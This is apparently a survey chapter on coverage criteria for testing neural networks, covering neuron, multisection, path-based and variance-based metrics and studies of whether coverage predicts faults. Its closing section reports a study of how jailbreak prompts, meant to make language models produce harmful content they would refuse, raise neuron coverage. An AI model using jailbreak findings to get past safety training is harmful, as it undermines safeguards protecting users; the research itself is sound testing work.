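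Byun and colleagues add that developers may retrain a model hundreds of times while tuning its settings, and that the type of neuron they choose can change the coverage score. A sigmoid neuron always outputs a number above 0, while a tanh neuron outputs a number between −1 and 1. If a neuron counts as covered whenever its output is above 0, a single input covers every sigmoid neuron but usually not every tanh neuron.

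The two kinds of neuron are closely related:

sigmoid(*u*) = ½ + ½ tanh(*u*/2)

A developer can replace every sigmoid neuron with a tanh neuron and adjust the weights so that the network gives exactly the same answers, but the test inputs' coverage may still fall. The labelled inputs remain useful after such a change, but the tester has to measure their coverage again.

### Constants in programs and networks

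Path coverage can also miss wrong numbers in ordinary programs. If the programmer had mistakenly written `age < 13` in the fare function, twelve-year-olds would pay the child fare, but the four tests with riders aged 8 and 30 would still cover every path and pass. Path coverage misses this fault for the same reason it misses the wrong weight in the example network.

A network differs in how much of its behaviour depends on such numbers. The fare function has five constants, and its two decisions separate the cases that the operator cares about. A small network that reads digits from 784 pixels, with 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, has 79,510 learned numbers. Sekhon and Fleming write that a network's code holds no information about its decision-making logic. This is nearly right, though the architecture limits which values each neuron can combine.

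Path coverage is no better at testing some conventional programs than at testing a network. A program that looks up fares in a table of 10,000 pairs of bus stops may have only one path, so a single test achieves full path coverage but checks only one fare. The tester can still compare every entry in the table with the operator's published fares, whereas nobody has a list of correct weights for a network.

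### Whether activation regions can replace paths

One argument for path-based testing is that activation regions are real units of computation, even though nobody designed them. Within each region, the network computes a single linear formula. With two inputs, that formula has three coefficients, so if the correct score is also linear there, agreement at three points that are not on a line guarantees agreement throughout the region. A network with 784 inputs would need 785 such tests per region, and the tester would have to know the correct scores, not just the correct digit.

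The reply is more practical if regions with similar patterns contain similar inputs. He and colleagues found evidence of this by classifying MNIST digits from their activation patterns alone. A nearest-neighbour method identified between 98.6% and 99.5% of the digits correctly, using patterns from five kinds of network. But a tester needs groups of inputs that the network classifies either all correctly or all incorrectly, and grouping by digit does not guarantee that. For example, a 4 that the network misclassifies as a 9 may have a pattern much like those of real 9s.

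Li, Cao and colleagues provide a way to measure how well a grouping separates right answers from wrong ones. Let *H* be 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *Z* be the group that an input belongs to. The variance of *H* then has two parts:

Var(*H*) = E[Var(*H* | *Z*)] + Var(E[*H* | *Z*])

The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance between them. If every group is homogeneous, the first term is zero, and one test per group, weighted by group size, gives the network's exact accuracy. In the example network, the total variance is 0.925 × 0.075, or about 0.069, and the average variance within paths is about 0.050. Grouping inputs by path therefore accounts for only 28% of the variance.

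They used this idea to choose which images to label, which matters when a label requires, for example, a biopsy to confirm whether a tumour is malignant. Their method selects a small sample whose activity in the last hidden layer resembles that of the full collection. It needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate accuracy equally well. Grouping images by the network's confidence worked very well when the training data matched the images under test, but did roughly three to four times worse than random sampling when they altered the training data.

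These results are good evidence that a network's internal activity can help testers, although the method uses ranges of output values instead of on-or-off patterns. It also estimates how often the network is wrong, which is easier than using one passed test to show that the network is correct throughout a region.

Another approach forms larger groups of inputs by ignoring most of the neurons. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a decision pattern as a list of on-or-off states for some of the neurons, and looks for patterns that guarantee a particular output. In the example network, having both neurons off guarantees a rejection, because the score is then zero. That pattern covers a quarter of all possible inputs, and all of them should be rejected, so one test can represent them all.

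*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns such patterns from data and tries to prove them. On a network that classifies MNIST digits, the tool found a pattern of 15 on-or-off conditions that matched 917 training images, all of them 2s that the network read correctly. The network was also right on 94.7% of the separate validation images that matched. The proof attempt ruled out six of the nine possible wrong digits within the range of values it examined, and ran out of time on the other three.

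The tool did fully prove a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule uses the ten scores in the final layer. It therefore amounts to little more than the fact that the network answers 5 when 5 has a high score and the other digits have lower ones. Even a complete proof of this kind guarantees only the network's answer, not that the image shows a 5.

To support the idea that one test can stand for a group, researchers would need to fix the groups in advance and show that they separate right answers from wrong ones on new natural images. The groups should also do this better than simpler ones, such as all the images that the network assigns to the same class. Gopinath and colleagues ran part of this test on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, using photographs of cars and trucks. CLIP had correctly classified every training image that matched their rule for correct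 answers. The results imply that CLIP classified 100 of the test images correctly and 49 incorrectly. The rule selected 103 test images, and CLIP was right on 69 of them, or 67%, the same share as in the whole test set. With 263,168 activation values per image and only 348 training images, the tool could easily have found chance patterns, so a larger trial might give a better result.

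## Measuring neuron coverage and its variants

One test is enough to cover all of a network's inference code, but no realistic test suite can cover all its activation patterns. Most substitutes for code coverage fall between these extremes and measure how strongly each neuron responds. A tool runs the tests through the network and records every neuron's output. The tester chooses which neurons to include and sets a rule for when a neuron, or part of its output range, counts as covered. The score is the fraction of items covered.

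Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, has the simplest rule. Let φ(*x*, *n*) be the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, *T* the test suite, *N* the set of neurons and *t* a threshold. Then

NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* in *N* : φ(*x*, *n*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

In the example network, the input (0.9, 0.5) gives both hidden neurons an output of 0.4. With a threshold of 0, this one test covers both neurons, so neuron coverage of the hidden layer is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, coverage is 0%. The value of the wrong weight, *v*, affects neither score, because *v* multiplies *h*₂ only after the tool has recorded *h*₂'s output.

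### Dividing each neuron's range

Under this rule, a neuron that once outputs 0.01 counts the same as one that the tests have taken through its whole range. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, defined several finer criteria. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, low*ₙ* and high*ₙ*. Their *k*-multisection coverage divides this range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

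KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

Two other criteria count outputs outside the range, which Ma and colleagues call corner cases. Neuron boundary coverage counts both ends, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper end:

NBC(*T*) = (neurons taken above high*ₙ* + neurons taken below low*ₙ*) / (2 × |*N*|)

SNAC(*T*) = (neurons taken above high*ₙ*) / |*N*|

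Because the ranges come from the training data, two networks with identical weights can get different scores from the same test. Suppose one developer trained the example network on inputs from the whole square, so that both neurons ranged from 0 to 1. Another developer got the same weights using only inputs with *x* and *y* up to 0.6, for which *h*₁ never exceeds 0.2 and *h*₂ never exceeds 0.6.

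| Score of the test (0.9, 0.5) | Trained on the whole square | Trained on *x* and *y* up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | 10% | 5% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Strong activation coverage | 0% | 50% |

With the narrower training data, *h*₁'s output of 0.4 is a corner case, so it falls in none of the neuron's ten sections. With the wider data, boundary and strong activation coverage stay at 0%, because no input in the square makes either neuron output more than 1. ReLU neurons never output less than 0, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% with either set of training data.

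One unusual training example can widen a neuron's range and make its corner cases harder to reach. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of changing the range's limits in LeNet-4, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The 10,000 standard test images gave 13.5% strong activation coverage. When they raised each neuron's upper limit by half the standard deviation of its outputs, coverage fell to 1.4%.

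*DeepGauge* also ranks the neurons within each layer. Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(*T*, *k*) = |{*n* in *N* : *n* is in the top *k* of its layer for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

In the example network, *h*₁ is more active than *h*₂ on input (0.6, 0.9) and less active on (0.8, 0.1), so these two tests give 100% top-1 coverage. With *k* = 2, any single input gives 100%, even (0.1, 0.5), for which both neurons output zero.

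A related measure, top-*k* patterns, records the *k* most active neurons in every layer for each test and counts the different combinations, or patterns. Nearly every test produces a new pattern, so the measure is little more than a count of the tests. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, even with *k* = 1.

### Settings that change the score

Changing only the threshold can move neuron coverage from nearly complete to nearly zero. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* measured neuron coverage for several networks on their standard test sets. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

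| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.7% | 100% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |

ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the four at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. Ma and colleagues point out that neurons differ widely in their typical outputs, so a threshold that one neuron nearly always exceeds may be too high for another to reach.

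Pei and colleagues' tool adjusts for this by rescaling each layer separately for every input, so that the smallest output becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

scaled output = (output − smallest in layer) / (largest in layer − smallest in layer)

This scaling creates a different problem, because the same scaled value can stand for very different outputs. In the example network, *h*₂ outputs 0.7 for (0.8, 0.1) and 0.1 for (0.4, 0.3), and scaling turns both into 1. For (0.9, 0.6), the two neurons' outputs of 0.5 and 0.3 become 1 and 0, so coverage at threshold 0 drops from 100% to 50% although both neurons are on. For (0.9, 0.5), the two outputs are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

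The number of sections has a similar effect on multisection coverage. The 10,000 digit images reached 70.4% of LeNet-4's sections when Ma and colleagues used 1,000 per neuron, and 39.7% when they used 10,000. Part of that drop is arithmetic. Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so 10,000 tests can fill 10,000 sections only if no two land in the same one. Even if a neuron's outputs fell evenly at random across its range, the tests would reach only about

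1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of the sections. With 1,000 sections, evenly spread outputs would fill practically all of them, so the 70.4% also shows that real outputs cluster in part of the range.

Testers must also choose which neurons to count. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in 176 layers of ResNet-50. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) counts 27,560 neurons in 54 layers of the same architecture, probably because it does not treat steps such as normalisation and ReLU as separate layers. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the neurons, threshold, scaling, sections and training data used to compute it.

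### Paths made of influential neurons

The criteria so far treat all neurons as equally important. *NPC* instead looks for the neurons that contributed most to each answer and joins them into paths. It builds what it calls a decision graph in four steps:

1. Run a training example through the network and take the score of the class that the network chose. Pass this score backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to their contributions. This method, layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the total in each layer equal to the original score.
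2. In each layer, keep the neurons with the largest positive shares until together they exceed a fraction α of the score. These neurons form the example's critical decision path.
3. Do this for all the training examples, then sort the paths for each predicted class into *k* clusters of similar paths.
4. Merge each cluster into one abstract path, keeping only neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of its paths. The abstract paths together make up the decision graph.

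In the example network, α affects which neurons the path contains. For the input (0.9, 0.5), *h*₁ contributes 0.4 to the score of 0.64 and *h*₂ contributes 0.24. With α = 0.6, the contributions must total more than 0.384, so the path contains only *h*₁. With α = 0.7, they must total more than 0.448, so the path contains both neurons.

The control-flow variant compares the path of each test with every abstract path for the class that the network predicts. In each layer, it divides the number of neurons that the two paths share by the number that appear in either. It then splits the scale from 0 to 1 into *m* buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach:

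SNPC(*T*) = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × *m*)

The data-flow variant uses the neurons' output values. In each cluster, it finds the training example whose path is most similar to the test input's, measures the distance between the two sets of outputs along the abstract path, and sorts those distances into buckets up to a chosen limit.

The comparison with control flow is loose because every neuron runs, whether or not it is on the path. The path therefore explains an answer but doesn't show which parts of the network ran.

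Full coverage also takes many tests. For one photograph classifier, *NPC* used 10 classes, 7 clusters per class and 200 buckets per cluster, which makes 14,000 buckets in each layer. A test reaches only seven of these, one for each abstract path of its predicted class, so a suite needs at least 2,000 tests. Some buckets are probably infeasible, because to reach the lowest ones the network would have to classify an image as a dog while using almost none of the neurons that usually lead to that answer.

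*NPC* evaluated the method on five image classifiers. At the chosen values of α, an average path contained between 13% and 41% of the neurons in a layer. Zeroing the outputs of those neurons changed between 95.8% and 100% of the predictions, while zeroing those of all the other neurons changed at most 12.5%. The second result is better evidence that the paths capture the neurons that matter to the prediction, because removing the most influential neurons would disrupt almost any network. However, many of the other neurons may already have had outputs near zero.

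Another experiment replaced between 1% and 10% of a suite of 1,000 inputs with misclassified images or adversarial examples. Both variants usually rose as the share of these inputs grew, and more steadily than the older criteria. The charts rescale each criterion's changes, so they show the direction but not the size.

*NPC* also reports that both variants correlate with how evenly a suite's predictions are spread over the classes. The average correlation was about 0.6 for suites of 100 inputs and stronger for suites of 500. Some of this correlation follows from the formula, because each class has its own buckets. With ten classes, a suite whose predictions all fall into the same class can't score above 10%.

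Measuring coverage for 1,000 inputs took 9 to 203 seconds, depending on the network and the variant, compared with 0.7 to 30 seconds for neuron coverage. These times exclude the initial analysis of the training data. The method works only for classifiers, and the tester has to choose α, β, the number of clusters and the number of buckets.

### Measuring spread instead of counting

Yuan and colleagues object to sorting neuron outputs into covered and uncovered, because the outputs vary continuously. Neurons in the same layer also often rise and fall together, which a neuron-by-neuron count misses. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should describe continuous outputs precisely and have no settings to choose. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's outputs are spread.

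For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For a pair of neurons, it is the covariance:

cov(*n*₁, *n*₂) = average of (*n*₁ − mean of *n*₁) × (*n*₂ − mean of *n*₂)

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A layer of *m* neurons has *m*² covariances, and its score is their average size, ignoring signs:

NLC of a layer = (1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|, summed over all *i* and *j*

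The score of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

To check that NLC reflects variety and not just the number of tests, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 test photographs with 100,000 noisy copies of 100 of them. They measured how much each suite added to the coverage achieved by the training data on ResNet-50. With 100 sections per neuron, multisection coverage rose by 28.4 percentage points with the noisy copies and only 8.5 with the test photographs. NLC increased more with the test photographs, by 1.03 compared with 0.47 for the noisy copies.

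Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether this is the right order. They found that noisy copies of 100 images, even randomly chosen ones, can preserve most of the variety in a full test set when variety is measured by the distribution of neuron outputs.

Their more basic objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lower the variance to

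(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

although the larger suite has tried everything that the smaller one did.

Adding tests can also lower NLC in the example network. The two tests that cover every branch, (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), give the hidden layer an NLC of 0.04. The seven tests that cover every path include both of these, but their NLC is about 0.027. A tester could therefore raise the score by deleting the other five tests.

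Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so their tool updates the score only when a new input would increase it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs +10 and −10 come first, the variance reaches 100 and the tool does not update the score for +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling two standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Without shuffling, repeated runs gave identical scores.

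NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot use it to work out how much remains to be tested. The CIFAR-10 test images raised it by 1.03 on ResNet-50, 404 on VGG16 and 0.61 on MobileNet. Its value depends on the scale of the weights too. Doubling every ReLU output in a layer and halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but quadruples the layer's NLC.

Differences in scale between layers also affect the total. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of it in every network they examined, so they recommend reporting each layer separately.

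Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum, arguing that nobody can currently eliminate wrong predictions. They add that full neuron coverage can mislead, since the CIFAR-10 training images alone reach 100% on ResNet-50 with a threshold of 0.2. They suggest that when the variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But after the outputs +10 and −10, no output between them can raise the variance, so a tester following this rule could stop after two tests without trying the middle of the range.

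### What a coverage criterion must satisfy

Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage criterion needs three properties. It must be monotonic, which means that adding tests never lowers the score. If suite *Y* contains every test in suite *X*, then

*f*(*X*) ≤ *f*(*Y*)

A coverage measure must also not depend on the order in which tests run, so that the same tests always give the same score. It needs a known maximum so that testers can set a target and know when to stop.

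These properties matter in practice. Guo and colleagues describe a typical process in which a program keeps altering inputs to raise coverage until coverage reaches a chosen level or the program runs out of computing time. Other programs use coverage to pick which inputs people should label. Without a known maximum, the chosen level is arbitrary. If coverage depends on the order of the tests, two teams with the same tests can report different results.

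Any criterion that counts how many items on a fixed list the tests cover satisfies all three. A new test can add items to the covered set but cannot remove any, the order of the tests does not affect that set, and the score is 100% when the set contains every item on the list. Neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and top-*k* coverage all work this way, as do both variants in *NPC* and the neuron-pair criteria that Sun and colleagues adapted from MC/DC.

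The list stays fixed only if the tester sets the thresholds and ranges before testing. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1, split into four equal sections, and four tests reach all four. If a fifth test gives an output of 10 and the tool stretches the range to include it, the first four tests all fall in the lowest section and coverage drops from 100% to 50%.

Two other older measures compare the outputs of whole layers. Surprise coverage measures how far each test's outputs are from those of the training data and divides the distances into buckets up to a chosen limit, so it also uses a fixed list. Cluster coverage counts groups of outputs that are farther apart than a threshold. If a tool starts a new cluster only when an output is farther than the threshold from the first output of every existing cluster, the count depends on the order of the tests. With a threshold of 1.5, the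 outputs 0, 1 and 2 form two clusters if 0 comes first but only one if 1 comes first.

| Measure | Adding a test at the end can lower the score | Order matters | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-*k* coverage | no | no | 100% |
| Both *NPC* variants and surprise coverage | no | no | 100% |
| Top-*k* patterns | no | no | all possible combinations, usually far too many to reach |
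| Cluster coverage, one input at a time | no | yes | none |
| NLC by its formula | yes | no | none |
| NLC updated only on increases | no | yes | none |

The three properties partly conflict with what Yuan and colleagues wanted, because someone has to choose where to divide a continuous range into a list of items. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure could still be monotonic and independent of order. A simple one is the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest outputs so far. It has no settings to choose and never shrinks, but for a ReLU neuron it usually has no known maximum, and after two extreme tests it would again not show which outputs in between had been tested.

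A known maximum may also be unreachable. Neurons that can never switch on keep neuron coverage below 100%, just as infeasible paths limit path coverage. Boundary coverage in the example network is limited to 50% for a similar reason.

A criterion can have all three properties without being useful. Line coverage of the inference code has them, but it is the same for any weights. Neuron coverage has them too, but in the example network it reaches its maximum after one test, even though the network gives the wrong answer for 7.5% of inputs.

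## Checking whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

Testers have proposed using neuron coverage to judge whether a test suite is thorough, to guide test generation, and to detect unusual inputs. The idea comes from ordinary software, where covering more statements makes tests more likely to find a problem, according to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). Researchers can check whether this also holds for networks by measuring the coverage of many suites and counting the faults each one finds. The result depends heavily on which suites they compare and what they count as a fault.

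### Early results

Early experiments with DeepTest, a tool that transforms road images to test steering networks, gave preliminary evidence that test suites with higher neuron coverage detect more defects. In another early experiment, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test images and found that coverage rose under most of their criteria. The experiment did not show whether other new images would have raised coverage just as much.

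Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried raising coverage deliberately. They started from two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. In one of the attacks, the program searches for the change to an image, δ, that minimises a weighted sum of

- a loss that is low when the network answers wrongly
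- the size of δ
- the unevenness of the neuron outputs within each layer.

By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks. Four of the networks read digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car. A defect was a successful attack. They also measured how natural the images looked, using two standard automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. For the last of these they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology:

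evenness = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*_K ln *p*_K) / ln *K*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in class *i*, and *K* is the number of classes. The result is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if all the answers fall in one class.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 results |
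| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Evenness suffered because some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed the images towards those classes.

These results are strong evidence against maximising neuron coverage in this way. They are weaker evidence about suites of ordinary images, because the search had to give less weight to fooling the network when it gave more to activating neurons. That trade-off may explain some of the negative correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that they found a lack of correlation, not a lack of causation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

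Other researchers, including Yan and colleagues in 2020, studied whether coverage is linked to the quality of the network rather than the quality of the test suite. Kim and colleagues summarise such work as showing that higher coverage does not always go with a better model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite a study in which retraining networks on inputs that raised coverage did not make them more robust to attacks.

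### The effect of suite size

Larger suites usually have higher coverage and find more faults, so the two can be correlated only because of size. In the example network, each neuron is on for half of all inputs, and the network gives the wrong answer for 7.5% of them. With a threshold of 0, random test suites would give these results:

| Number of random tests | Average neuron coverage | Chance of finding a wrong answer |
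|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 32.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 79.0% |

Coverage and fault detection rise together across suites of different sizes, but not among suites of a single test. An input that turns on both neurons gives 100% coverage and has a 6% chance of revealing the fault, while an input that turns on exactly one neuron gives 50% coverage and has a 12% chance.

A fair experiment therefore has to compare suites of the same size. An experimenter who adds faulty inputs to a suite should also add the same number of harmless inputs to a copy of the original suite and compare the two.

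### What to count as a fault

Most studies of neuron coverage count adversarial examples as faults, which makes coverage look better at finding faults than it is. An attack alters images in ways that cameras do not, so it can push neurons outside their usual range. Boundary coverage then rises even if the network's output stays the same.

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They made small adversarial changes to 1,000 images without changing the network's answers. They expected these images to have lower coverage than the full set of 10,000 test images, but only their own criterion, NLC, gave that result. They concluded that the other criteria responded to the alterations rather than to errors.

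Counting adversarial examples also gives too much weight to a single weakness. An attack can produce thousands of altered copies of a few images, and all the copies may fool the network for the same reason. Natural errors can repeat too. If a network misreads every 7 with a bar through its stem, it will make 50 errors on a test suite with 50 such digits, all because of one problem.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues dealt with both problems by using natural images and counting each group of similar errors as one fault. Across four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults. They note that earlier studies also found no significant correlation in natural test sets, even when one appeared after adversarial inputs were added.

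They had more success with geometric diversity, which measures how varied a suite's images are without running the network under test. A separate, ready-made network describes each image as a list of features. These lists form the rows of a table *V*, and the diversity of suite *S* is

*G*(*S*) = det(*V V*ᵀ)

where *V*ᵀ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped. The determinant, det, is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image instead has features (0.9, 0.1), it closely resembles the first, and diversity falls to 0.01.

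Geometric diversity was positively correlated with the number of faults and took less time to compute than coverage. Some of the correlation may come from the method, which uses image features both to measure a suite's diversity and to group errors into faults. Geometric diversity is zero if a suite contains two images with identical features, and it does not work for suites with more images than features.

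Kim and colleagues point out more generally that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In the fare function, for example, a single test with an adult in zone 3 covers only 50% of the branches but reveals the mistaken surcharge of `price * 1.4`, while two tests that cover every branch can miss it. A suite of only failing tests could therefore have low coverage, and a good criterion need not rank it above a broad suite that passes.

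They recommend evaluating criteria on real faults or on mutants, which are copies of a network with a planted fault. A test suite kills a mutant if it distinguishes the mutant from the original. In a small trial with 101 mutants, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44, and a version with adversarial changes that did not change the original network's answers killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but the result does show that they are not useless, as Yuan and colleagues had assumed.

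The mutants came from DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults imitating real mistakes by developers. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), DeepCrime plants these faults before training, so they affect what the network learns. This makes them more like faults introduced during development than adversarial examples are.

### Wrong answers and harmless noise

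Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, made the comparison with harmless inputs that earlier studies often lacked. They tested seven criteria on transformer language models of 110 million to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made two more suites of the same size by changing characters or words. In the noise suite, the changes left the model's answer the same. In the error suite, attack programs chose changes that made the answer wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not affect its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

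Adding either suite to the original texts raised coverage by similar amounts. These are some of the results for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama 2:

| Criterion | Increase with noise | Increase with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
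| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

The 22-point jump in boundary coverage is not good evidence that the criterion detects errors, because the noise suite also raised coverage. For encoder-decoder models such as T5, noise raised it by 20.8 points, more than the 19.9 points for errors.

Ren and colleagues report the average extra coverage from errors as 0.32% in one passage and 0.28% in another, and the rounded figures in their table work out at 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are very small. In the table, noise raises coverage by an average of 4.6 points and errors raise it by 4.8, so about 95% of the increase is unrelated to wrong answers.

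The difference is probably real for some criteria, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations of criterion, setting and type of model. But a tester who sees coverage rise by five points cannot tell from that alone whether the new inputs revealed many errors or none.

A language model computes each neuron's output separately for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text, which may have hidden part of the effect. If a neuron outputs 1 for one token in a 20-token text and 0 for the others, the average is only 0.05. A criterion that recorded the highest output might separate errors from noise better.

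### Recognising a varied suite

Coverage was a much better measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made by slightly altering a small subset of them, one of the same size as the original and one larger. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage and the smaller altered suite the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds at which coverage was already close to 100%.

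Part of this order is expected, because a larger suite usually has higher coverage than a smaller one of the same kind. Comparing the originals with the larger altered suite is a harder test, because the originals are the better suite but contain fewer texts. In classification, the originals had higher coverage in 30 of the 33 cases. On Llama 2, for example, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the originals, 36.2% for the larger altered suite and 26.3% for the smaller one.

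Kim and colleagues' objection to noisy copies applies here too, since the altered texts may keep much of the originals' variety. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only real texts. It compares 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Boundary coverage on Llama 2 rose from 31.3% to 32.7% when the number of texts from one class doubled, but reached 45.0% when the additional texts came from a second class.

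Aghababaeyan and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between coverage and variety in natural images. The two studies used different models and measures, but the kind of suite may also matter. Ren and colleagues deliberately compared very different suites, such as one of thousands of near-copies and one of thousands of separate texts. Coverage may reflect differences of that size but not the smaller ones between ordinary test suites.

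A tester can therefore treat low coverage from a large suite as a sign that many of its inputs are similar. If the inputs have labels, counting the examples in each class is a simpler way to check whether the classes are balanced. Coverage is more useful for unlabelled inputs, for instance when a team can label only a few thousand of them and wants a varied selection.

### Guiding a test generator

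A test generator can use coverage to decide which inputs to keep altering. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text produced a wrong answer, their program saved it as a finding. If the text raised coverage without producing a wrong answer, the program queued it for further changes. Each run stopped after 10,000 altered texts.

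| Guidance | Texts that produced a wrong answer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria raised the share of wrong answers from 15.89% to 20.45%, which is 29% more wrong answers. The paper's abstract reports this increase as 4.56 percentage points, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match the results table. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 wrong answers.

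For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured how much the altered texts reduced the BLEU score, which compares a model's output with a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.11%, while changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%. The guidance took about 7,700 seconds, or just over two hours.

The gain may not come entirely from coverage. The guided program keeps some altered texts and alters them again, so its later texts can contain several changes, while the baseline applies random changes to the original texts. More changes make a wrong answer more likely, but they also make the text's meaning more likely to change, in which case a different answer may be right. A better baseline would keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random, and alter them again. It would also have the same computing time, since random generation could produce more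 texts in the time the guided program takes to measure coverage.

These results are compatible with the failures reported by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who made coverage a goal of the search for each image. Ren and colleagues used coverage only to decide which altered texts to keep. The evidence somewhat supports this more limited use if the tester combines several criteria and checks that the generated inputs still have the same correct answer as the originals.

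### Attack prompts and ordinary prompts

Researchers have also applied neuron coverage to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model write harmful content it would normally refuse to produce. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts of different kinds. Averaged over four models, neuron coverage in the attention layers rose by 15.23% with jailbreaks and by 3.16% with paraphrases of the original questions. In the models' other main layers, jailbreaks raised it by 2.96%.

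The difference does not depend on the size of the suite. Replacing 500 ordinary questions with attack prompts, which kept the total at 1,500, still raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 10.7% on average. However, adding either paraphrases or attack prompts raised the number of top-*k* patterns in those layers by about 33%, in line with the one-third increase in the number of prompts.

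Coverage might have risen because the attack prompts were dangerous or only because they were unlike the ordinary questions. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so the attacks had no trained refusals to overcome. Coverage still rose in both, and Pythia-12B had the largest increase of the four, 24.07%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in attack prompts may be one reason for the increase.

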